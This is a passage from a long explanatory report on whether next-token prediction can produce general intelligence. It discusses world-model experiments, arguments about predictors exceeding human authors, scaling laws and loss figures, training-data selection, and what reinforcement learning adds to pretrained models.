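A system that is unsure of its decoding can reasonably lean towards common sentences, as people do when reading bad handwriting. The results suggest that GPT-4's decoding was unreliable enough for this to affect its accuracy greatly. They don't show that it had no decoding procedure, since guessing common sentences would almost never produce the improbable ones it got right. McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable cases are harder for these models. They mostly used simple prompts, and they acknowledge that written-out reasoning can raise accuracy substantially. An earlier version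 of the paper, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), calls it remarkable that a next-word predictor can use such a cipher at all.

The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), repeated the tests on o1, which did much better on many of them but showed the same general pattern. Reinforcement learning apparently weakened the influence of probability on o1's performance without removing it. Much stronger models have appeared since, so o1's results are a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

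### More varied data and different objectives

Several experiments suggest that predictors learn more coherent models from more varied data. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also trained a model on random walks through Manhattan. This model scored 50% for compression and at least 99% on both measures of distinction, and it completed nearly all its routes even with detours at 10% of steps.

This model was larger than the shortest-route model and had much more training data, which may partly explain its advantage. But the researchers also trained a model of the same larger size on shortest routes, with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic. That model had over ten times as much data as the original shortest-route model, yet it scored only 5% for compression and also failed badly after detours. The variety of routes therefore probably mattered more than model size or the amount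 of data. Random journeys show what can happen after a bad turn, while efficient journeys don't. Published writing may have a similar gap, because authors usually remove their mistakes.

Whether a model learns the underlying process can also depend on the form of its training text. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) varied how often the written-out reasoning in that text stated the current state of a problem. Models trained on frequent statements learned to derive each state from the one before, while those trained on infrequent statements relied more on pattern recognition and often reached the right answer through incorrect steps when the researchers disturbed their reasoning. Frequent statements made the models more accurate but also more sensitive to such disturbances.

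Changing the training objective has had mixed results. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that multi-token prediction made a network's internal states more alike when they led to the same place. On random graphs, the similarity between states that would reach the same point two steps later rose from 0.05 to 0.23.

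Training networks to predict two steps ahead also taught them connections that don't exist. Suppose the data contains only the paths A→C→E and B→D→E. A network trained this way learns that both C and D lead to E. In a minimal model of this case, Zhong and colleagues found that the training also strengthened the connection from A to D, which never occurs in the data.

Their remedy adds two penalties to the loss. One penalizes differences between the network's forecast of its later internal state and the state it reaches, which resembles LeCun's proposal to predict representations. The other keeps the forecast close to the network's representation of the correct future token. They report fewer illegal shortcuts and better recovery from disturbances, on artificial graphs and on the Manhattan taxi data. On street networks, the similarity between internal states that shared a destination and a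 next position was 0.22 with next-token prediction, 0.32 with four-token prediction and 0.38 with the added penalties. The graphs in these similarity tests had only 100 points, so it is still unclear whether the improvement carries over to language.

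## Whether a predictor of human text is limited to human ability

The ceiling argument is that the best possible model of human text is the process that wrote it, so a predictor can at most match the people who wrote the text. Silver and Sutton (2025) accept much of this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They think that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently but probably can't produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields, because existing text doesn't contain the next theorem or scientific breakthrough. They suggest that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing their ideas against the world.

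A ceiling at the level of skilled people wouldn't rule out general intelligence as defined here. A model that equalled good lawyers at law and good chemists at chemistry would be more versatile than anyone alive. A ceiling at the level of the average author would be a more serious objection. Recent AI systems have proved theorems that no person had proved, though not through prediction alone.

### Why predicting an author can be harder than being one

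The best-known reply is *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023). He argues that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the author, because the author can write anything while the predictor has to work out what the author will write. If someone making up nonsense words ends with "mongo", a predictor would have to know an extraordinary amount about how that person thinks to give the word a 20% chance in advance. Similarly, an actress who could predict exactly which mistakes you were about to make, and act them out, would be less error-prone than you.

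Text can be harder to predict than to write, because the writer may have had information or tools that the predictor lacks. A web page might list a hash, which is a short code computed from a piece of text, followed by the text itself. Computing the hash is easy, but a model that reads the hash first would have to work out the text from it to predict what comes next. Scientists can likewise report the results of an experiment without having foreseen them. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives the example of doctors writing up cases of an unknown disease. They can record that a bat farmer arrived with a cough and later had a fever without understanding why, but a model that reliably predicted the fever would need something like a theory of the disease. The internet also contains games between chess engines that no human could beat, and a model would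 have to play about as well as the engines to predict their moves well.

So the loss continues to reward improvement after a model matches the people who wrote its training text. People aren't especially good at next-token prediction. An early direct comparison, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, reached the conclusion in its title when models were much worse than people at most other things.

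Yudkowsky also calls it a mathematical truth that a GPT's training task is harder than being a human. This claim is less convincing. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a predictor would become much smarter than a person in the limit, but doubted that the task's difficulty means much for a system far from that limit. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move before choosing yours. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the time takes no skill.

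Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, added that networks and brains both have limited resources, so they can't predict everything. Trying to predict someone's random errors would be as wasteful as trying to predict lottery numbers. The most efficient way to predict systematic errors is often to reproduce the process that causes them, which would make the predictor resemble the author after all. Yudkowsky's examples therefore show that the objective doesn't limit a predictor to human ability, but they leave open how capable a real network would become.

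### What a limited learner can extract

Finzi and colleagues argue that a learner with limited computing power can learn more than the process that generated its data contains, and they introduce a measure called epiplexity to show why. They trace the ceiling argument, which concludes the opposite, to the fact that no model can have a lower expected loss than that process.

Epiplexity applies the minimum description length principle with a time limit. Among all programs P that can predict the data X within a running time T, take the one that gives the shortest total description:

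P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[−log₂ P(X)]

epiplexity = |P*|

Here |P|, the program's length in bits, measures the structure that a learner with that much time can extract, and the second term measures what still looks random to that learner. One can roughly estimate epiplexity from the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. The area is small for random data, because the loss stays flat, and for very simple data, because the loss drops at once. It is larger for data with a lot of learnable structure, because the loss declines gradually over a long period.

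Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to illustrate that programs of almost the same length can produce data with very different amounts to learn. These automata are rows of cells, each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours, and each possible rule has a number. Finzi's team ran three rules for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The loss settled quickly for rule 15, never improved for rule 30 and kept falling for rule 54.

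In their next experiment, they started with a random row of 32 cells, ran rule 30 for only four steps, and hid the first h cells of the starting row from the model. The program that generated the data only had to apply the rule and delete some cells, but the model had to predict the final row, which meant working out the hidden cells from the part of that row it had already seen. It learned to do this, and its loss fell to h bits per row, the minimum possible, since nothing reveals the hidden cells beforehand. But the computing power this took grew exponentially with h. The researchers think this fits a strategy of trying every possible starting row and discarding those that don't match the output. There are 8 possible starting rows when three cells are hidden, and 1,024 when ten are.

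A second experiment used Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the present one. For each sequence, a random table gave the probability of each of eight symbols following each of the others, and the generator used this table to produce 512 symbols. The model received only part of the table. It first learned to use the entries it had, and later also learned to estimate the missing ones from the symbols that had followed each one so far. The generator did no such estimation, because it looked up the probabilities in the full table. The model's final loss matched the theoretical figure for using both methods. Epiplexity was highest when the table was partly hidden, because the model then needed two methods instead of one.

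As in the Game of Life, a learner without enough computing power to run the generator may have to learn the patterns it produces instead. Finzi and colleagues applied rule 54 repeatedly and compared two kinds of model. One had to predict the final row directly, while the other could write out the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct model did better, and it extracted more structure as its computing power increased. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and the researchers think the model was learning to recognise these patterns and predict their collisions. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and epiplexity fell sharply, presumably because the model had learned the simple rule and could apply it repeatedly. The researchers inferred these explanations from the measurements. They expect such drops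 in epiplexity to be rare with natural data, where more computing power should usually reveal more structure.

These experiments refute the general principle that a predictor can't learn what its source never used. They are much weaker evidence about human text. An author's unwritten knowledge, such as the culprit's identity in a murder mystery, is a kind of hidden input, and inferring it takes a skill that the author didn't need. But good human readers have that skill too, so a predictor that surpasses the author in this way may not surpass people in general. The first experiment also gives sceptics some support, because an ability that requires twice the resources for each additional hidden bit soon becomes impractical.

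Epiplexity also measures only how much structure a model has learned, not whether that structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues tested whether it is useful by training models on chess games written in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict, because the model had to infer the moves that led to it, and it raised epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the model trained this way was much more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much, though no better at chess puzzles. Harder text can evidently teach a model more, at least if the model can make gradual progress on it, which the networks in the star-graph task could not do.

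### Why a model may write no better than its authors

A model could know more than its authors and still write no better than they do, since the training rewards it for continuing text as they would have. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a precise version of the ceiling argument for what a model writes. Suppose k experts answer the same questions and each contributes equally to the training data. If expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y | x), the model with the lowest loss gives it the average of these probabilities:

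P(y | x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y | x) + f₂(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)]

On these assumptions, the model's expected score is the average of the experts' expected scores, so it can't exceed the best expert's. If three experts are right 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, a perfect predictor of their answers is right 50% of the time.

The proof assumes that the program picks answers in proportion to the model's probabilities. Developers can change this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program follows the probabilities exactly. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable token, which here is the experts' most common answer. Suppose chess players find the good move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among ten bad ones. At a temperature of 1, the model also plays the good move 40% of the time. Near 0, it plays the good move nearly every time, because each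 bad move has a probability of only 6%.

Zhang and colleagues tested this limit with chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on text records of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, and others saw games by players rated up to 1300 or 1500. In matches against the chess engine Stockfish, at a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached ratings of around 1500. The 1000 model was therefore about 500 points stronger than the best players it had learned from, and by the usual rating formula it should score about 95% against them.

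The lower temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by an average of only about two percentage points per position. The gain was over five points in some positions, which suggests that much of the improvement came from avoiding blunders at critical moments. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. The stronger players' moves were also less varied in positions common enough to compare, so a vote among those players can correct less.

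Voting works only if people make different mistakes. If 60% of the players choose the same bad move, a low temperature makes the model play it every time. Voting also can't find a move that hardly anyone considers. Zhang and colleagues say their result shows that the model removes errors, and is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

### Combining what different people know

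In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied two further ways for a model to outperform its sources. They invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could already know them, and had simulated experts write paragraphs that mixed true and false statements.

The first experiment confirmed the effect of voting. Each of 100 experts knew only a fifth of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A small GPT-2 model trained on their paragraphs answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but at a temperature of 1 it was only about as accurate as a single expert.

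The second way is to rely on the people who know each subject. It doesn't assume that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, and it can succeed even if most people share the same misconception, so long as those who know a subject write about it more than those who don't. In this experiment, each expert knew only 10% or 1% of the facts, mostly within particular subjects. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to what they knew. This is probably a large part of why a chatbot can discuss both cryptography and international law. People who know nothing about cryptography seldom write about it at length, but the method works less well on subjects where everyone has an opinion.

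The third way is to combine facts that are split between experts. One expert might know who founded a company, and another where that founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the separate facts and on 80,000 examples of combinations that a single expert could have made, then asked it for combinations that no single expert could have made. It got 34% right, compared with about 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the separate facts in more varied ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model state the intermediate fact before answering raised it to over 60%. Writing out the connection helped for the same reason as in the example of the climate of France's capital.

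A model with these abilities could outperform any individual across a very wide range of tasks, which is enough to refute the simple version of the ceiling argument. But Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills, which matters most to Silver and Sutton.

### When better prediction stops bringing more truth

None of these methods helps much with a question that nearly everyone gets wrong or can't answer. Suppose a model had worked out a cure for Alzheimer's disease from findings scattered over thousands of papers. Given the words "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", it should still predict that the writer will say there isn't one yet or recommend something that doesn't work, because that is what people write. A model that gave the real cure would have a higher loss.

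Early in training, a model's answers become more accurate as its predictions improve, because a model that can't add also predicts sums badly. Once it has learned roughly what the writers of its training text know, more of the remaining improvement comes from predicting their particular mistakes, digressions and phrasing, which doesn't make its answers more accurate. A model might even become more accurate than those writers at some stage, then lose that advantage as it learns to reproduce their errors more exactly.

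This argument is strong when applied to what a base model will write if given the start of a text, but much weaker when applied to what the model has learned. Othello-GPT had a representation of the board, even though the lists of moves it was given did not describe the board. A language model could likewise contain a correct conclusion that is hardly ever the most probable continuation, although getting the model to state it is difficult in practice.

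Sutskever told Patel he disputed the claim that next-token prediction can't surpass human performance. He suggested asking a good enough network what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. He said the insight would come from data about ordinary people. A network that understood how thoughts and characteristics lead to behaviour could extrapolate to someone with far greater mental ability, though not indefinitely.

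That may work for modest extrapolations, such as an unusually careful version of a real expert. More ambitious ones are harder because a good predictor also accounts for where such a text would come from. A page headed "From a medical textbook published in 2060" is almost certainly fiction or somebody's experiment with prompts, so the best prediction is invented medicine. A cleverer prompt might rule out fiction, but it might need to include so much information that its author would nearly have found the answer already. Fine-tuning on questions and good answers makes the model's usual response more helpful, but the model still predicts the response of a particular kind of answerer, who doesn't know the cure either.

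In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Tom Shlomi proposed a version better supported by the training data. Many texts state an outcome before describing what led to it. If the training data included chess games with the winner named first, a prompt could state that White wins and the model would supply the moves. The model would have real examples connecting victory with good play, whereas it has no examples of textbooks from 2060. Another commenter, titotal, objected that the model would still be matching patterns in human games, while engines such as Stockfish are designed to play well and easily beat the best humans. Using the approach to find a cure or a proof would also depend on how reliably people had reported the outcomes in the data.

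The gap between what a model knows and what it writes also depends on where its ability comes from. Christiano distinguished between asking a model directly how a news story will end and having it predict, step by step, how a person would reason about the ending. If the second works better, the model gets some of its ability by copying useful human methods, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. He expected predicting human reasoning to be the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable tasks until they were far more capable than GPT-4. A model that relies on copying has no source of methods beyond those people have written down, but it could apply them with more knowledge than any one person has.

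## What scaling next-token prediction has produced

As developers increase a model's size, training text and training computation, its loss falls along a predictable curve. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, ranks this among the most important empirical findings in deep learning. Developers can use the curve to estimate a model's loss before training it, but it is much harder to predict what the model will be able to do at that loss.

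### A formula for the loss

The best-known version of the curve comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results.

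Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in about equal proportion. DeepMind had trained its earlier model Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

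Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, give the original constants to more decimal places than the paper itself: E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. For Chinchilla, the formula gives

1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 ≈ 1.92

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, so this is 2.77 bits per token. For Gopher, the sum is 1.693 + 0.053 + 0.221 ≈ 1.97. Gopher's larger size lowers the sum by 0.03, but its smaller amount of text raises it by 0.08.

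The formula also predicts diminishing returns. Ten times Chinchilla's training computation, split evenly between parameters and tokens, would close about 30% of the gap between its loss and the floor. Ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which would take a hundred times the computation, would close half the gap but lower the total loss by only 6%.

Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original results from a chart and fitted the formula again. Their floor is higher, at 1.82, which puts Chinchilla 0.16 above it instead of 0.23. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and its constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla, based on two other methods, and the new constants also give about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal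 Scaling* that this ratio holds even though the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts are ambiguous by up to 15%.

### What the floor means

The floor is a property of the text rather than the model. In De Giuli's fits for OLMo, it is 0.69 bits per character for Wikipedia and 1.20 for poetry, because poets choose less predictable words. A record of fair coin tosses has a high floor that any predictor can reach immediately, so the height of the floor doesn't measure how much intelligence is needed to reach it.

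Researchers can't measure the floor of natural text directly, so they extrapolate from models that are still above it, and their estimate depends on details of the fit. Schaeffer and colleagues found that adding or subtracting up to 40 million parameters from every model's count could move Hoffmann's floor anywhere between 1.57 and 1.90. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, used a floor of about 0.46 bits per byte for web pages from August 2026, with a range of 0.38 to 0.48. Leaving the floor out of the fit also distorts the rest of the curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that doing so changed the estimated exponent by nearly a factor of two in one set of models.

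A model that reached the floor would be the perfect predictor described in the ideal-predictor claim, at least for that kind of text. The gap between a model's loss and the floor doesn't show which abilities the model lacks. Chinchilla's gap is about 0.33 bits per token, calculated with the original constants. In the earlier example, where one token in 1,000 required reasoning, learning to reason saved 0.004 bits per token, so a model could close nearly all of the gap without learning to reason.

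A very capable model could also have a high loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build such a model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary English badly because it would give no probability to words containing Z, but it could still do excellent work.

### What models gained as the loss fell

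A surprising early result was that GPT-3, which OpenAI had only pretrained, could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Given a few English words with their French translations, it could translate another English word. Nobody had trained it specifically to translate, and its parameters didn't change while it read the examples. Next-token prediction rewards in-context learning because text is full of tables, lists and exercises whose pattern a reader has to work out from the first few entries.

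Chinchilla's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 43.6% with no examples in the prompt to 58.5% with five and 66.7% with ten. The examples probably helped by making the prompt resemble text in which people answer correctly, rather than by teaching the model the answers. This matters because the model would otherwise predict popular mistakes. On general-knowledge questions, going from five examples to 64 raised its score only from 31.5% to 35.5%.

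A sceptic can explain some in-context learning as a blend of memorised texts. A model might sort a short list of numbers because it has seen hundreds of programming tutorials that sort similar lists, without a method that works for lists of any length. Early models often succeeded with one wording of a task and failed with another, which fits that explanation. But a blend that covers enough cases is useful, and the grokking experiments showed that training can eventually replace memorised answers with a rule.

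Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. The formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 2.4% below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in academic subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. The gain was much smaller on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where Chinchilla scored 80.8% and Gopher 79.2%.

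This unevenness arises partly because errors compound over tasks with many steps, as in LeCun's formula. If any mistake ruins a 20-step task, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from 12% to 82%, and reaching 99.9% raises it to 98%. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like an ability that appears suddenly and then plateaus.

Averages over many tasks are smoother. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of 31 public models from a range of developers on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics with the number of bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. The correlation between average bits per character and average score was −0.93, and it was about −0.95 within each of the three areas. A straight line predicted the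 average scores with a typical error of about 3 percentage points.

This is good evidence that better predictors tend to be more capable, across models with different designs and training data. It doesn't establish that lower loss caused the higher scores, since more computation and better data could improve both. Huang and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because they had apparently trained on some of the test questions. The study also covered only base models that were already fairly good, on inputs of at most about 2,000 tokens. The benchmarks have known answers and a maximum score of 100%, so the fitted line can't be extended to unfamiliar research problems.

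### GPT-4.5

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who tried it before release, said it had used ten times as much pretraining computation as GPT-4. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* reports that he found everything a little better, but in ways that were hard to point to. In an informal poll he ran, people preferred the older GPT-4o in four of five comparisons. OpenAI's own testers preferred GPT-4.5 for 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type of query.

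OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) gives these benchmark scores. The last column is for o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
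| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o on every test. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, it scored 62.5% to GPT-4o's 38.2%. But o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 in competition mathematics. More pretraining evidently added a lot of knowledge and some reasoning ability. The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because both models also had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 partly on data derived from smaller models.

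The original GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, described it as "not a frontier model". Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reports that an updated version omitted this statement. According to the card, the evaluation group METR estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take about 30 minutes. In METR's quick tests, its performance fell between that of GPT-4o and o1.

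OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, nevertheless called GPT-4.5 proof that scaling could continue, saying in The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm* that it matched what the company expected from the next tenfold increase in computation. Chen and the disappointed testers could both be right. If ten times the computation removes only about 30% of the excess loss, a model can match the predicted loss exactly and still seem only slightly better.

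Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) quotes Bob McGrew, who had previously held Chen's job, as saying that pretraining "isn't dead". He argued that it wasn't the best use of computation in 2025, because o1 did better on most problems. He was comparing uses of additional computation, which leaves open how far pretraining could eventually go.

### What laboratories reported in 2026

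Much more direct evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 of the company's base models, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured them on a fixed set of its own code that it kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

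Raschka (2026) takes these figures as confirmation of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and they are hard to reconcile with the view that gains from pretraining had run out by GPT-4.5. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, followed with his own company's curve, which also falls over time. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) says loss can forecast how capable a model will be after pretraining.

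OpenAI's figures cover only code, however, and the loss alone doesn't show whether the company used more computation, used better methods, or trained on text that had become more like its own codebase. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns afterward. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

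A smaller company, Magic, has published losses on more kinds of text. In Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the loss on worked solutions to new mathematics problems falls from 0.89 bits per byte to 0.77, 0.65 and 0.59 as computation rises roughly tenfold at each step. The last step improved the loss about half as much as the one before. Losses on private code and on research papers that were unpublished at the time of training followed a similar pattern. Magic also reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation. A scaling curve therefore describes one training method, and a better method can reach the same loss with far less computation.

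### Why the choice of text matters so much

Better methods include choosing better training text. Networks learn common patterns before rare ones, and ordinary web pages contain far more celebrity gossip, news and forum chatter than advanced mathematics or AI research. While a model is weak, getting better at predicting web pages also improves its arithmetic and simple code. Later, most of the remaining improvement in prediction comes from learning other things, such as the conventions of particular websites, so mathematical ability improves only slowly as loss falls.

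Suppose one token in 10,000 on the web belongs to advanced mathematics. A model that lowers its loss by one bit on each of those tokens lowers its average loss by only 0.0001 bits. If a developer selects text so that a tenth of the tokens are advanced mathematics, the same skill lowers the average by 0.1 bits, a thousand times as much.

On this account, models learn mathematics late because it is rare in their training data, not because people find it hard. A good model can have a lower loss on a proof than on a personal blog, since the argument limits what the next line can be, while the blogger may change the subject at any moment. A small model trained mainly on mathematics could then do better at mathematics than a much larger one trained on the whole web.

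Huang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Models' mathematics scores correlated much more weakly with compression of web pages than with compression of mathematics papers. A developer who wants a model that is good at mathematics should therefore pay attention to its loss on mathematical text, which the average loss over web text can hide.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much the choice of text has contributed to that progress. They trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data reduced the computation needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, while better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

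Their largest runs used nearly 60,000 times less computation than Chinchilla, so the proportions could be different for leading models. Newer datasets may also contain more text that resembles the benchmarks. Still, the result suggests that much of the progress attributed to scale came from choosing which text the model learns to predict. Developers lack some of the text they need because hardly anyone has written down the full process of finding a new theorem or running a research project. They can pay experts to write it or generate it with other models.

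### Whether a predictor of chosen text is still "prediction alone"

This report's definition counts a base model as prediction alone, whatever text it learned from. Selecting the text doesn't change the objective, and schools also choose what their students read. But when developers select the text, the model doesn't have to discover which text is worth learning from. Success with selected text is therefore evidence that prediction can teach a network to reason, but weaker evidence that intelligence would emerge from predicting the whole internet at a large enough scale.

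Synthetic text, which already makes up about two thirds of K2-Horizon's main pretraining data, is a harder case. If a model rewrites an encyclopaedia article as questions and answers, the facts still come from people, and rewriting just makes them easier to learn. But suppose a model writes 100 attempts at a proof, a proof checker accepts three, and the developer trains a new model to predict those three. The new model is trained with the ordinary next-token loss and never receives a reward, yet the checker's results determine which attempts it learns from, much as a reward would in reinforcement learning.

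When a system is trained on text of this kind, we can no longer tell from its loss function whether it learned from prediction alone. It matters more whether people had already written down the knowledge in the text or somebody found it by trial and error. A base model trained on enough accepted proofs might become an excellent mathematician by predicting tokens, but the search that produced those proofs would be partly responsible.

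## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained predictor

A developer can use a proof checker to train the model that wrote the attempts, making it more likely to write proofs that pass, rather than to select text for a new model. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works wherever a program can check an answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running tests on code. Nearly all the evidence that language models reason well now comes from models trained this way. How far that evidence supports the claim that prediction alone can yield general intelligence depends on whether the training creates new abilities or brings out ones the model had already learned from prediction.

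### How checkable rewards train a model

The model receives a problem and writes out its reasoning and a final answer. This attempt gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, so the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success a score of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed ones less likely, in proportion to the scores. The reward doesn't indicate which steps mattered, but over many problems the steps that tend to lead to right answers become more likely.

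If all 16 attempts in a group fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, this happens to 85% of groups. With a chance of one in a million, only about one group in 62,500 contains a success. So even if reinforcement learning creates new abilities, it relies on pretraining for the first successes.

### Counting repeated attempts

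To find out what a model can do at its best, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a pass@100 of about 63%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a test, and training leaves it always right on 40% of the problems and always wrong on the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 40%, but the base model would have solved 41% of the problems within five attempts and over 99% within fifty. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, although it can solve fewer problems even with many attempts.

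### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with versions trained by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. On all six sets of problems, the trained versions solved more when allowed only a few attempts. Between tens and hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. Two other trained models started nearly 30% ahead of their base models on hard competition problems but eventually fell behind.

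Some of the base models' correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would get about 23% of them within 256 tries each. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. Of 25 such problems in a set of school-level questions, the base model had solved 24 with at least one valid chain of reasoning, and the trained model 23. Of 6 such AIME problems, the base model had done so for 5 and the trained model for 4. These samples are small, but they make it hard to attribute the base models' successes to luck.

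The base models also gave high probability to the reasoning written by the models trained with reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time made models find good reasoning more reliably without giving them new kinds of reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs did extend the range of problems it could solve. They expected that longer training, or many rounds of interaction with an environment, might change this result.

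Much of this dispute depends on what counts as already having an ability. A base model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts has the ability in one sense, but its user still needs a way to identify the correct attempt. Errors also accumulate over a long task, so even if reinforcement learning only makes good steps more likely, that can determine whether the model succeeds.

### Getting more from a base model by sampling differently

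If reinforcement learning only concentrates a model on its own best reasoning, a different way of sampling from the model should have the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power α > 1 and rescaling, which shifts probability toward answers that were already likely.

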